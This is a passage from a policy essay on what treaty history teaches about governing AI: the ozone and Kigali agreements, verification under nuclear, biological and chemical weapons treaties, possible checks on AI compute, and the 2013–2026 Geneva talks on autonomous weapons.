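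*A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out* (Gareau, 2010) contrasts the elimination of almost 95 percent of CFC use under the Montreal Protocol with the delayed phase-out of methyl bromide, a pesticide covered by the same treaty. American strawberry and tomato growers said they had no adequate replacement, and the United States obtained exemptions for them for years after the 2005 deadline. The US government had pushed for the original treaty and had been meeting the same partners for two decades. If membership had changed the government's aims in general, it should have been more willing to give up methyl bromide too.

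The other comparison is between how the US Senate treated two climate agreements, Kyoto and the Kigali Amendment. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners. They do not harm the ozone layer, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and Kyoto had limited them together with carbon dioxide. In 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down under the Montreal Protocol. The Kigali Amendment came with trade limits, financial help for poorer countries and an industry ready to sell substitutes. The Senate approved it in 2022 with more than 20 Republican votes. In *How to enforce climate agreements with trade measures*, published in the Oman Observer, Barrett and his co-authors present the amendment as proof that the Montreal method works for climate.

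Both comparisons suggest that the low cost of compliance and the high cost of refusal mattered more than shared meetings and principles. Gradualists can still credit the step-by-step approach with much of the success on ozone. The 1985 resolution set a date, the talks gave companies a reason to look for substitutes, and the treaty was already in place when the evidence worsened. In 1985, states almost certainly could not have agreed to end CFC production. But the ozone convention's general duties contributed little to the later success, and the climate convention's equally general duties did not lead to the same result.

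### What would have to be true of AI

A substitute for dangerous AI would give developers and users most of what they want with less of the risk. To reduce misuse, it could be a training method that makes a model reliably refuse to help build weapons without making it worse at ordinary work. The company with the best method could expect to gain, as DuPont did, from a rule that made its competitors use one too. The method could be developed after talks began, but companies would have to believe that a rule was coming.

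Limits on the most capable models are a harder case. If capability itself is the danger, a company or army that wants the strongest model can't substitute a weaker one. The American position on halons suggests governments would protect military uses first.

Ozone negotiators also had a measurement that no government controlled. CFCs spread through the whole atmosphere, so scientists can detect a violation without entering the country responsible. In 2018 researchers reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI has nothing equivalent, because companies control most of the computing power, test results and incident records. Joint tests by several countries' AI safety institutes would be a start, if each institute could run the test on the same model and publish the results.

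States that stay out could lose access to markets, chips or models, as in several proposals for AI clubs. A group that required a common test could still admit models from outside countries if they passed it, much as the ozone treaty made an exception for outsiders that met its limits. But the United States and China can supply themselves, as China and India could in 1989. They also supply most of the models that the rest of the world uses, so a ban might harm the group more than it harmed them.

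A trade threat against the United States might work. The United States kept its 2002 steel tariffs after losing at the World Trade Organization, but lifted them when the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus. But that dispute concerned one industry, and AI matters far more to American power than steel did. A fund that gave poorer countries access to computing could bring more countries into an agreement, but neither of the two great powers needs the money.

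To show that AI agreements are changing a veto player's aims, one would need to see it accept something it had refused before, while other likely causes stayed the same. Suppose the United States and China use their incident channel for two years, and Washington then agrees to share company records with Beijing after incidents. This would be good evidence if the same administration had earlier refused, no disaster had occurred, no cheaper safeguard had appeared and nobody had offered or threatened anything new. The evidence would be stronger if the officials who used the channel had asked for the change, and if the next president kept it. Neither more signatures nor a rule that American companies already met would show that Washington's aims had changed.

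An earlier sign might come from companies. If developers that had opposed international testing began spending money to meet a future standard and asked their governments to impose it abroad, they would be doing roughly what DuPont did in 1986. Support for testing that costs them nothing would be much weaker evidence. Nothing in the agreements of 2023 to 2026 provides either sign yet. The closest case is the principle of human control over nuclear weapons and major military decisions, but there is no evidence that Biden or Trump had to give up a system he wanted in order to accept it.

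## Whether inspection can be added after the promise: nuclear, biological and chemical weapons

Even if a reluctant government comes to want stricter AI rules, its rivals will want proof that it follows them. Designers of AI treaties disagree about whether the first agreement should include a way to verify compliance or leave that to later protocols.

Governments have added inspections after some weapons agreements but not others. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles, and fifteen years later they accepted each other's inspectors. They and many other states also agreed in 1972 to ban biological weapons, but that ban still has no inspectors.

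| Field | Agreement | Checking powers | Who allowed or blocked the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear material | IAEA Statute, 1957 | International inspectors, only at sites a state submits | The US and the Soviet Union allowed it |
| | Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | International inspectors, for all nuclear material in states without nuclear weapons | The agency's board allowed it after Iraq's secret programme came to light |
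| | Additional Protocol, 1997 | More information, and short-notice access to more places | Each state decides for itself; Brazil and Iran are among those without it in force |
| US and Russian missiles | First limits, 1972 | Each side's own satellites | The Soviet Union blocked inspection until the mid-1980s |
| | INF, 1987, and START, 1991 | Inspectors from the other side | Both governments allowed a successor |
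| | New START, 2010 | Up to 18 inspections a year | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 |
| Biological weapons | Convention, 1972 | No inspectors | The US rejected a protocol in 2001 |
| Chemical weapons | Convention, 1993 | International inspectors from the start | A large majority added powers in 2018, against Russia's wishes |
| Nuclear tests | Partial ban, 1963 | Each side's own instruments | The US and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections |
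| | Full ban, 1996 | A global monitoring network; inspections only once in force | Nine states whose ratification the treaty requires |

### Nuclear safeguards before and after Iraq

The founding statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) let it inspect nuclear projects only if it had assisted them or the states involved had asked it to. Early inspections therefore covered single reactors and shipments of fuel, often because the exporting country insisted. A state that bought a reactor under inspection could still build another without inspection.

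The Non-Proliferation Treaty closed much of this gap. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to put all their nuclear material under safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounting and inspection. Each of these states gives the agency an inventory and reports later changes, and inspectors compare the reports with what they find. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have no such duty, although all have voluntarily opened some civilian sites.

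This exemption helps to explain why the superpowers supported a system much stronger than the ones they accepted for themselves. The Baruch Plan, by contrast, would have sent inspectors to both. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading.

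In practice, inspectors went mostly to places that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the UN Security Council found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter, although they had visited the site regularly.

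The IAEA's board responded first by deciding that existing agreements already allowed some stronger methods, such as testing dust for traces of enriched uranium in places that inspectors could enter. Wider access needed new legal authority, so in 1997 the board approved a model agreement called the Additional Protocol. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) explains that the agreement is meant to let the agency give assurance about undeclared activities as well as declared ones. Under it, states must report on everything from uranium mines to factories that make centrifuge parts, and inspectors can visit many more places, usually at 24 hours' notice.

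No government could stop others from accepting these powers, because each state signs its own protocol with the agency. By 30 June 2025, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil has not joined and opposes making the protocol the standard for everyone.

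But if each state can choose, some will stay on the old terms for decades. In 2005 the board tightened an arrangement that excuses states with very little nuclear material from most reporting and inspection. Twenty years later, 13 states still had the old version, and the IAEA says it can no longer draw any conclusion about them. The agency's work is also slow in states where it has the wider powers. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) notes that the agency has given 75 states its strongest finding, which is that all their nuclear material is in peaceful use, but is still evaluating another 63.

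Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but never ratified it. According to a timeline from ABC 17 News, it stopped applying the protocol in February 2021, almost three years after the United States left the 2015 nuclear deal. Since Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran has also kept inspectors out of most of the places covered by its basic safeguards agreement. Iran has given access to one of 22 facilities, according to a European Union statement. In February 2026, Iran wrote to the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable" (IAEA, 2026).

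The agency therefore cannot account for about 440 kilograms of uranium that Iran had enriched close to weapons grade. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's board referred Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. By mid-November the referral had not reopened the sites. Russia or China could veto any new penalty there, so even the world's best-developed inspection system ultimately depends on a body in which the great powers have a veto.

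### American and Russian missiles

Under the 1972 agreements, each superpower could check on the other only with its own equipment, mainly satellites. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide weapons from them. Satellite images could show how many missile silos a country had but not how many warheads were inside each missile, so the agreements limited launchers rather than warheads.

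Soviet leaders had long regarded inspection as spying. That changed under Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and lower military spending. The 1987 INF treaty with the United States banned a whole class of land-based missiles, and each country's inspectors watched the other destroy its missiles. Each country could also keep inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for up to thirteen years.

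The United States also had to reduce its demand for inspections almost anywhere at short notice. When it looked as though Moscow might agree to them, American officials and defence companies realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access to their own sites.

Inspection expanded again under START and resumed under New START after a gap of more than a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Before the pandemic, they made eighteen visits a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

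The two governments agreed to pause these visits in 2020 because of COVID-19. In February 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the United States took similar steps in response. The Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* reports that Putin refused to resume unless Washington ended its support for Ukraine and brought France and Britain into arms control talks.

Both sides still signalled that they were keeping to the main limits, according to Chatham House's *The US and Russia’s nuclear weapons treaty is set to expire* (2026). In January 2025 the US State Department was highly confident that Russia had not exceeded these limits on a large scale, but said it might have gone slightly over the warhead limit during 2024. Without inspections, American intelligence could apparently rule out a large breach but not a small one.

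New START allowed only one extension, of five years, and the United States and Russia had used it in 2021. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump said the offer "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. But on 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he called for a new and better treaty instead. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on one. The Trump administration also says future arms control is impossible without China, which means a third government could block an agreement.

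Obligations and inspections had grown for decades before both disappeared. The expiry date made this easier, because either government could end the system by not agreeing to a replacement. IAEA safeguards are harder to end this way because they normally last as long as a state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which its members extended indefinitely in 1995.

### A biological ban without inspectors

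In the late 1960s Britain proposed banning biological weapons first and leaving chemical weapons for later, because it expected a biological ban to be easier to agree on. The resulting convention bans the development and possession of biological weapons. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where an accused permanent member could veto an investigation. The Soviet Union expanded its secret biological weapons programme after signing, and President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

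Governments began negotiating an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 1995. By July 2001 the chairman had a 218-page compromise text. Speakers for more than 50 of the roughly 55 participating states had supported it as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, then said his government could not accept the text, even with changes.

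Mahley's main argument in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that inspection could not work for biological weapons. Thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of American facilities could be relevant to the convention, and the list kept changing. A treaty could require only some of them to report, and inspectors could visit only some of those. Most visits would take place in the countries least likely to have a weapons programme.

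Such a check could be weak. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant facilities, the treaty requires 500 of them to report, and inspectors visit 100 of those 500 each year. A secret programme in a randomly chosen facility would have a 1 percent chance of a visit in any year. A careful government would reduce that chance to zero by choosing a facility that did not have to report.

Mahley also objected that visits could expose trade secrets and American work on defences against biological attack. A competitor might learn something useful from a factory's layout or capacity alone.

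Supporters of the protocol wanted a government considering a secret programme to be less sure of hiding it, which was a more modest aim than catching every violation. The American statement gives a good reason to doubt that routine visits would find much, but a less convincing one for having no inspections at all. Visits to a suspicious site, for example, would not depend on a random sample.

The talks might have failed even without the American rejection. Mahley quoted another delegation's demand that members dissolve their separate export control arrangements, which the United States wanted to keep. Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports that in December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiating process, and that the members suspended their review conference.

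Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) created a working group to strengthen the treaty in 2022. The group works by consensus. By late August 2026 it had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of its draft report. Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks, reports in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that Iran and Russia had objected at recent sessions. American delegates questioned references to "legally-binding" verification. The group scheduled its last session for 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027.

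The figure of 93.5 percent overstates progress, because states can abandon any agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. Even if the report succeeds, it would mainly create a body to give scientific advice, another to promote cooperation, and a further working group to discuss verification. Sending inspectors would still require several more negotiations, more than half a century after the ban. Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

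### A chemical ban with inspectors from the start

The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer to write. The biological convention committed its members to keep negotiating on chemical weapons, but the chemical treaty did not open for signature until January 1993. During the 1980s, Iraq killed thousands of people with chemical weapons. A 1925 treaty already banned their use in war, but Iraq could legally make and keep them.

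The completed treaty created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and relevant factories to it, and its inspectors visit the factories and oversee the destruction of the weapons. By July 2023 members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles.

Mahley accepted that inspection was suited to chemical weapons. For economic reasons, companies make the most important ingredients in a limited number of plants, which need recognisable equipment because the chemicals are toxic and corrosive. Inspectors can therefore visit the declared plants repeatedly, and an undeclared plant is suspicious in itself.

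A member can also demand an inspection at any site in another member's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority vote within twelve hours. No government is known to have used this power, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and invite a demand in return.

The members also strengthened oversight after the treaty took effect. In 2017 Russia used its veto in the Security Council to end the work of a UN body that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give that task to their own organisation. Russia voted against the decision but had no veto in that vote.

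Even with inspection from the start, the chemical weapons ban was not completely effective. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up its declared weapons, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used chemical weapons again. Still, the OPCW had the staff, laboratories and legal right to investigate, which the biological convention lacks.

### The test ban and its monitoring network

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, so the United States wanted inspections. It asked for about seven a year, the Soviet Union offered two or three, and the two countries left underground tests out of the treaty. After that, most of the world's nuclear tests took place underground.

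In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to the equivalent of 150,000 tons of TNT. They planned to check compliance from a distance, using seismic measurements and an exchange of geological data. American officials doubted that these methods were accurate enough, and the United States did not ratify the treaty. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, and two years later they added a protocol that allowed on-site measurements. The treaty then entered into force, sixteen years after it was signed.

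The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for monitoring and on-site inspection, but it still lacks nine of the ratifications it needs to enter into force. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The states that signed built most of the monitoring system anyway. A preparatory commission in Vienna runs more than 300 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories, which detect shock waves, sound and radioactive particles. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017. Governments can build such a network without the treaty in force because each country volunteers its own stations and because the data have other uses, including tsunami warnings.

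On-site inspection has no such workaround because it requires the treaty to be in force. The United States has accused Russia of very small tests that the network was not designed to detect, and inspectors can't go to the site to check.

### What let inspection grow

Exposing a secret weapons programme is not enough to bring inspection. In the early 1990s the world learned that Iraq had hidden a nuclear programme and that the Soviet Union had hidden a biological one. The Iraqi discovery led to the Additional Protocol within six years, but the Soviet one helped to start the talks that failed in 2001.

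A better explanation is who would have to let inspectors in. The Additional Protocol placed most of its burden on states without nuclear weapons. The United States accepted a version that lets it exclude anything related to national security. The biological protocol would have sent inspectors to American drug companies and defence laboratories, and the American government rejected it.

Powerful states have sometimes opened their own sites to inspectors. When they did so under the INF and chemical weapons treaties, they had decided to give up the weapons, and inspectors knew what to look for. Deciding to give up the weapons is not enough by itself. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 but has not accepted inspections under the biological weapons treaty.

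Institutions and voting rules also mattered. The IAEA and the OPCW had inspectors and governing bodies that could act without unanimous support. The biological convention has only a small support unit, and its working group needs consensus. In 2001 the other governments could in principle have adopted the protocol without the United States, but they probably thought it would be worth too little without the country with the largest biodefence programme among them.

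Gradualists can cite the two cases in which Washington and Moscow added inspection about fifteen years after making a promise. But these are not independent evidence, because Gorbachev changed Soviet policy in both. The earlier treaties may still have helped by giving negotiators agreed definitions and years of practice in discussing compliance, but they did not change Soviet policy on inspection before he came to power.

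Waiting for a treaty with inspection can take just as long, as it did for the chemical convention. But that convention's members could then use the inspection powers they had accepted, while members of the biological convention have spent decades discussing whether to create any. This favours including at least a small inspectorate in the first binding AI agreement, even if it has little to inspect at first.

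### Which checks on AI are feasible now

AI has something in common with both chemistry and biology. The most powerful training runs need large data centres that only a few companies and governments can afford to build. But the same chips can train a new model, run an existing one or do ordinary scientific work, so inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing just by finding them.

The number of sites to check depends heavily on the threshold. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions a threshold for clusters of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Few sites are that large. The MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100s would cover far more sites, and finding them all would be closer to the problem Mahley described.

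Reporting on chips and data centres could begin soonest. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a registry that would track each chip from the factory to its owner, and a requirement that sellers check who is buying. Both need new laws and cooperation from companies more than new technology. The registry would work best for new chips. Governments would have to take an initial inventory of chips already sold, which would miss smuggled ones.

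Inspectors could then check a declared site without counting every chip. Suppose a data centre reports 100,000 chips but has secretly moved 1 percent of them elsewhere. If inspectors check 300 listed places at random, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one chip missing (1 − 0.99^300). The result would be almost the same for a site ten times larger. Sampling would not help them find a data centre that the government had never declared. Failure to detect undeclared sites was the main weakness of nuclear inspections before 1991.

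Satellites can help detect the largest undeclared sites, because these need big buildings, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity. Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger without any right to inspect it. Missile verification was at roughly this stage in 1972. Satellites are much less useful for detecting a training run spread over many smaller sites. Uncertainty about a few extra Russian warheads hardly affected the nuclear balance, but a single hidden training run could matter a great deal.

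On-site inspection is also technically possible, but to establish what the chips are doing, inspectors would need records or software access that companies guard closely. Hatz cites Ding's research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing more complex technology required more trust because each side risked revealing sensitive information. An agreement between the United States and China might therefore start with counting chips and add access to training records later.

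Governments can already test models that developers give them, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. METR's access to Anthropic's internal data shows that outsiders can examine a company's research as well as its finished products. But tests cannot yet certify a model as safe, and inspectors checking compliance with a treaty would also need to know that the company had shown them its most capable model.

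Controls built into chips are the least ready. Al Ramiah and colleagues discuss chips that stop after a set amount of computation or need a renewable licence to keep working, but acknowledge that some of their proposals, particularly those that modify hardware, are not ready to deploy. Such controls would also not cover chips already in use unless owners agreed to replace or modify them.

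## The autonomous weapons talks in Geneva, 2013 to 2026

The talks on autonomous weapons are the longest-running international negotiation on a use of AI. They run by consensus, the same rule that has held up the Biological Weapons Convention's working group, so any one state can block an agreement. Most of the states in the talks now want to negotiate rules, and they have spent years trying to persuade the rest. If a patient majority can persuade a state that is able to block an agreement, these talks should show signs of it.

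Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human approval. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. A remotely piloted drone does not count if its operator chooses the target, and some autonomous weapons do not use AI, as Anews explains. Campaigners want to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict other autonomous weapons. Russia and the United States answer that existing humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight, already applies to all of them.

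### The convention and its consensus rule

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework convention that states adopted in 1980. It has 128 parties and five protocols, which set rules for particular weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Magnus Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that favours a treaty, and his reports are the most detailed public account of the 2026 talks.

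A sixth protocol, on autonomous weapons, would not bind Russia or the United States without their consent, but both still have reasons to prevent one. Other governments could use it as a standard to criticise Russian and American weapons, and some of its rules might eventually become customary law.

The parties to the CCW decide everything by consensus. Yvette Issar of the Quaker United Nations Office, quoted in Løvold's *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026), argues that consensus has "gradually shifted from an aspiration to a requirement". Many international bodies can settle procedural disputes by voting, but the CCW cannot, so a state can stop a meeting before it starts by objecting to the agenda. States had obstructed earlier meetings in this way, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025) suggests that this made it hard to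 find anyone willing to preside over the 2026 conference.

### Ten years of talks before a draft

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal meetings of experts on autonomous weapons. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records three, from 2014 to 2016. The parties then set up a formal group of governmental experts, open to all of them. In November 2018 supporters tried to move the subject to a higher level of discussion but failed, mainly because of Russia and a few other countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*.

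The group's first substantial result was a set of eleven guiding principles in 2019. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, one is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. The principles are not binding and don't specify what a commander must do to remain responsible.

Supporters hoped to open treaty negotiations at the review conference of December 2021. These conferences take place about every five years and set the direction of the convention's work. Russia, India and the United States were among the countries that doubted the need for a new treaty, according to a Reuters report relayed by Newstes.ru. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings and a mandate to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (United Nations, 2022). A campaigner predicted that countries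 such as Austria and New Zealand would start negotiations outside the convention. They did not, and five years later both were still proposing a treaty inside it.

The 2023 mandate was more specific. It required the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which let governments discuss the contents of a treaty without agreeing that the result would be one. The Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft in 2024 and revised it after each round. The experts spent thirty days of formal meetings on it over three years.

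Supporters used these years to win over other governments. The Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024) lists meetings of Caribbean, West African and Asia-Pacific states in 2023 and 2024, and a global conference in Vienna. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly called for a treaty by 2026. At the start of the experts' first session of 2026, just over 40 states supported negotiations based on the chair's draft. By the end of that week more than 70 did, including a group of African states, WILPF reports.

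### What the experts agreed, and what they cut

The experts adopted their final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the chair's summary in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of a preparatory meeting, it contains:

- a description of what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon
- a statement that humanitarian law applies to these weapons
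- a requirement for control and human judgment, so that their use complies with the law
- measures to reduce risks at each stage of a weapon's life
- measures on responsibility and accountability

For years the group had been unable to agree on the first of these, as the American delegate said at the same meeting. Negotiators would have needed a description like this for any treaty.

Consensus required major concessions, though. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes to provisions that most states supported. The final version drops references to weapons design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas the draft covered international law as a whole, including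 human rights law.

The removal of predictability from the text may matter most, because the Red Cross wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and a treaty would need a term like that to define them. According to the chair, the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances, which keeps part of the idea.

OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다*, by a member of a South Korean peace group who attended the session, describes two disputes over word order. In one, the Red Cross, Pakistan, Brazil, Austria, Norway and Bangladesh wanted the description of these weapons to refer to a "group of specific targets", but the final text refers to "the specific group of targets". Pakistan warned that a profile, such as anyone who wears a uniform and carries a weapon, might count as a specific group. A machine that picked its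 own targets from everyone who matched the profile, possibly including a farmer in a khaki shirt carrying a long tool, could then fall outside the definition.

The other dispute was over changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Egypt objected that if control came first, a state might claim to comply just by fitting the machine with a safety device. The United States led the push for the change, supported by Britain, Israel, Japan and South Korea. China sided with Ireland, Norway, Pakistan and Brazil in wanting to keep the original order. The new order stayed, but Ireland and Norway won an extra sentence requiring humans to judge which measures the law requires and carry them out, however a state exercises control, for instance by limiting the area and time in which a drone operates.

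Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and that the resulting text was well below its expectations. It still wanted to use the text as the basis for negotiations. Russia welcomed the text too, but said its position on regulation had not changed. It saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and thought each state should choose its own form of human control.

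### What the General Assembly votes show

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so supporters could show their numbers there.

| Vote | Subject | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023, in committee | First resolution on autonomous weapons | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| December 2024, full Assembly | Led to a two-day meeting in New York | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| October 2026, in committee | Called for negotiations on an instrument | 163 | 5 | 9 |

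The majority hardly changed in size, although the second resolution asked for more, but the opposition became more powerful. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025). In 2026 the United States and Israel joined them. Because the two resolutions asked for different things, the American vote does not prove a complete change of policy, but it gives no sign that a decade of talks had brought the United States closer to a treaty.

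The figure of 163 also overstates the support for binding rules, because an "instrument" can be voluntary guidelines. By September, 76 states had backed negotiations in the experts' group. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 states that spoke in favour of a treaty at the November conference. A campaigners' database lists 130 that have signalled support at some point.

Of the 76, 70 were parties to the convention, more than half of its 128 parties. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can have a conference convened to negotiate a new protocol, as Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points out. The 70 have not used this power, though Panama suggested exploring it in September. The conference would still have to agree on a protocol, and if it followed the convention's usual practice, Russia could block the text there instead.

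Other states had reasons not to negotiate without the holdouts. South Africa, which wanted a clear negotiating mandate, warned against moving the talks to another forum because the CCW brings together states with different security interests. South Korea wanted all the major states involved. Russia, India and the United States also wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, where each of them has a veto.

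### How "negotiate a protocol" became "elaborate an instrument"

States had three proposals to consider when the review conference opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol within a year, as Løvold (2026) describes in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the committee on the subject, proposed 30 days over two years, also to write a protocol. The United States proposed five years of work on a non-binding instrument.

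Russia blocked the agenda before debate could begin. The European Union has attended as an observer since 1995 and has often used its time to condemn Russia's war against Ukraine. Russia would agree to start only if observers spoke at the end of the day and "in a non-politicised manner", and if any party could stop an observer from speaking by complaining. Russia had already used the same demand to stall two smaller CCW meetings the previous week. Ireland called the demand "a prospective veto" over what observers could say, and the United States also objected. No other state supported it, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, which relays the German agency DPA.

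That did not matter under the consensus rule. The Straits Times reports in *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’* that six hours after the talks had halted, the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, was still looking for a way to resume them. States met informally behind closed doors for most of the week. This avoided the objection to the agenda but excluded the observers, which was close to what Russia had wanted.

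A clear majority supported Schialer's proposal early in the week, and about a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline. The table shows what happened to the text after that, based on Løvold's account in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026).

| Draft | What states would do | What they would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Schialer's proposal, 23 October | Negotiate | A draft protocol by 2028 |
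| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate" | A "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate | A "framework protocol", mostly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Negotiate | A "protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus" | "An instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
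| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus" | "An instrument" |

Delegates apparently did not know what a "framework protocol" would be, because the CCW is already a framework convention. By Friday night, technicians preparing for the world chess championship had taken over the main hall. The delegates moved to a smaller room, and at one point fifteen of them negotiated on a staircase, according to an AFP report that HeadTopics reposted as *UN killer robots talks run into overtime as Russia blocks consensus*.

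Nearly all the concessions came from the majority. *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a Brazilian diplomat who spoke to Politico, countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept "negotiations" of any kind, which made him hard to bargain with.

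The final mandate covers 2027 and 2028. The expert group will develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement that law, along with other possible measures. It will report in 2028 and is expected to recommend what legal form the instrument should take. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. A binding protocol remains possible, but Russia or the United States could block it, either in the group or when the parties decide what to do with the report.

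### Who stopped the treaty

One diplomat told AFP on the last night that only one delegation was actively opposing negotiations. Russia seems to have been solely responsible for the last change, from "negotiate" to "elaborate", and for the loss of the words "prohibitions and restrictions". But the text it rejected at 2:00 already left open whether the instrument would be binding, because the majority had stopped insisting on a binding one to satisfy the United States as well as Russia.

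This fits Tsebelis's theory, because the American veto would have remained without the Russian one. If Russia had stayed away, the conference would probably have agreed to negotiate prohibitions, though not necessarily in a treaty. The Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, seems to have meant this when he told journalists that "nobody's innocent" and suggested that other countries were behind Russia.

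It is not entirely clear which countries resisted binding rules. Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel all did. Reports conflict on the European powers and on China.

Sources disagree about whether France and Germany want binding rules. Both joined more than 40 states in a joint paper on the talks, published by the United Nations (2025). Article 36, a British campaign group, lists both among the states that called for negotiations that year. According to IBTimes UK, NPR counted them among at least 50 countries that wanted a strict timetable for negotiating binding rules. But according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, the Guardian reported that France, Germany and Britain opposed a new binding law and argued for a non-binding agreement.

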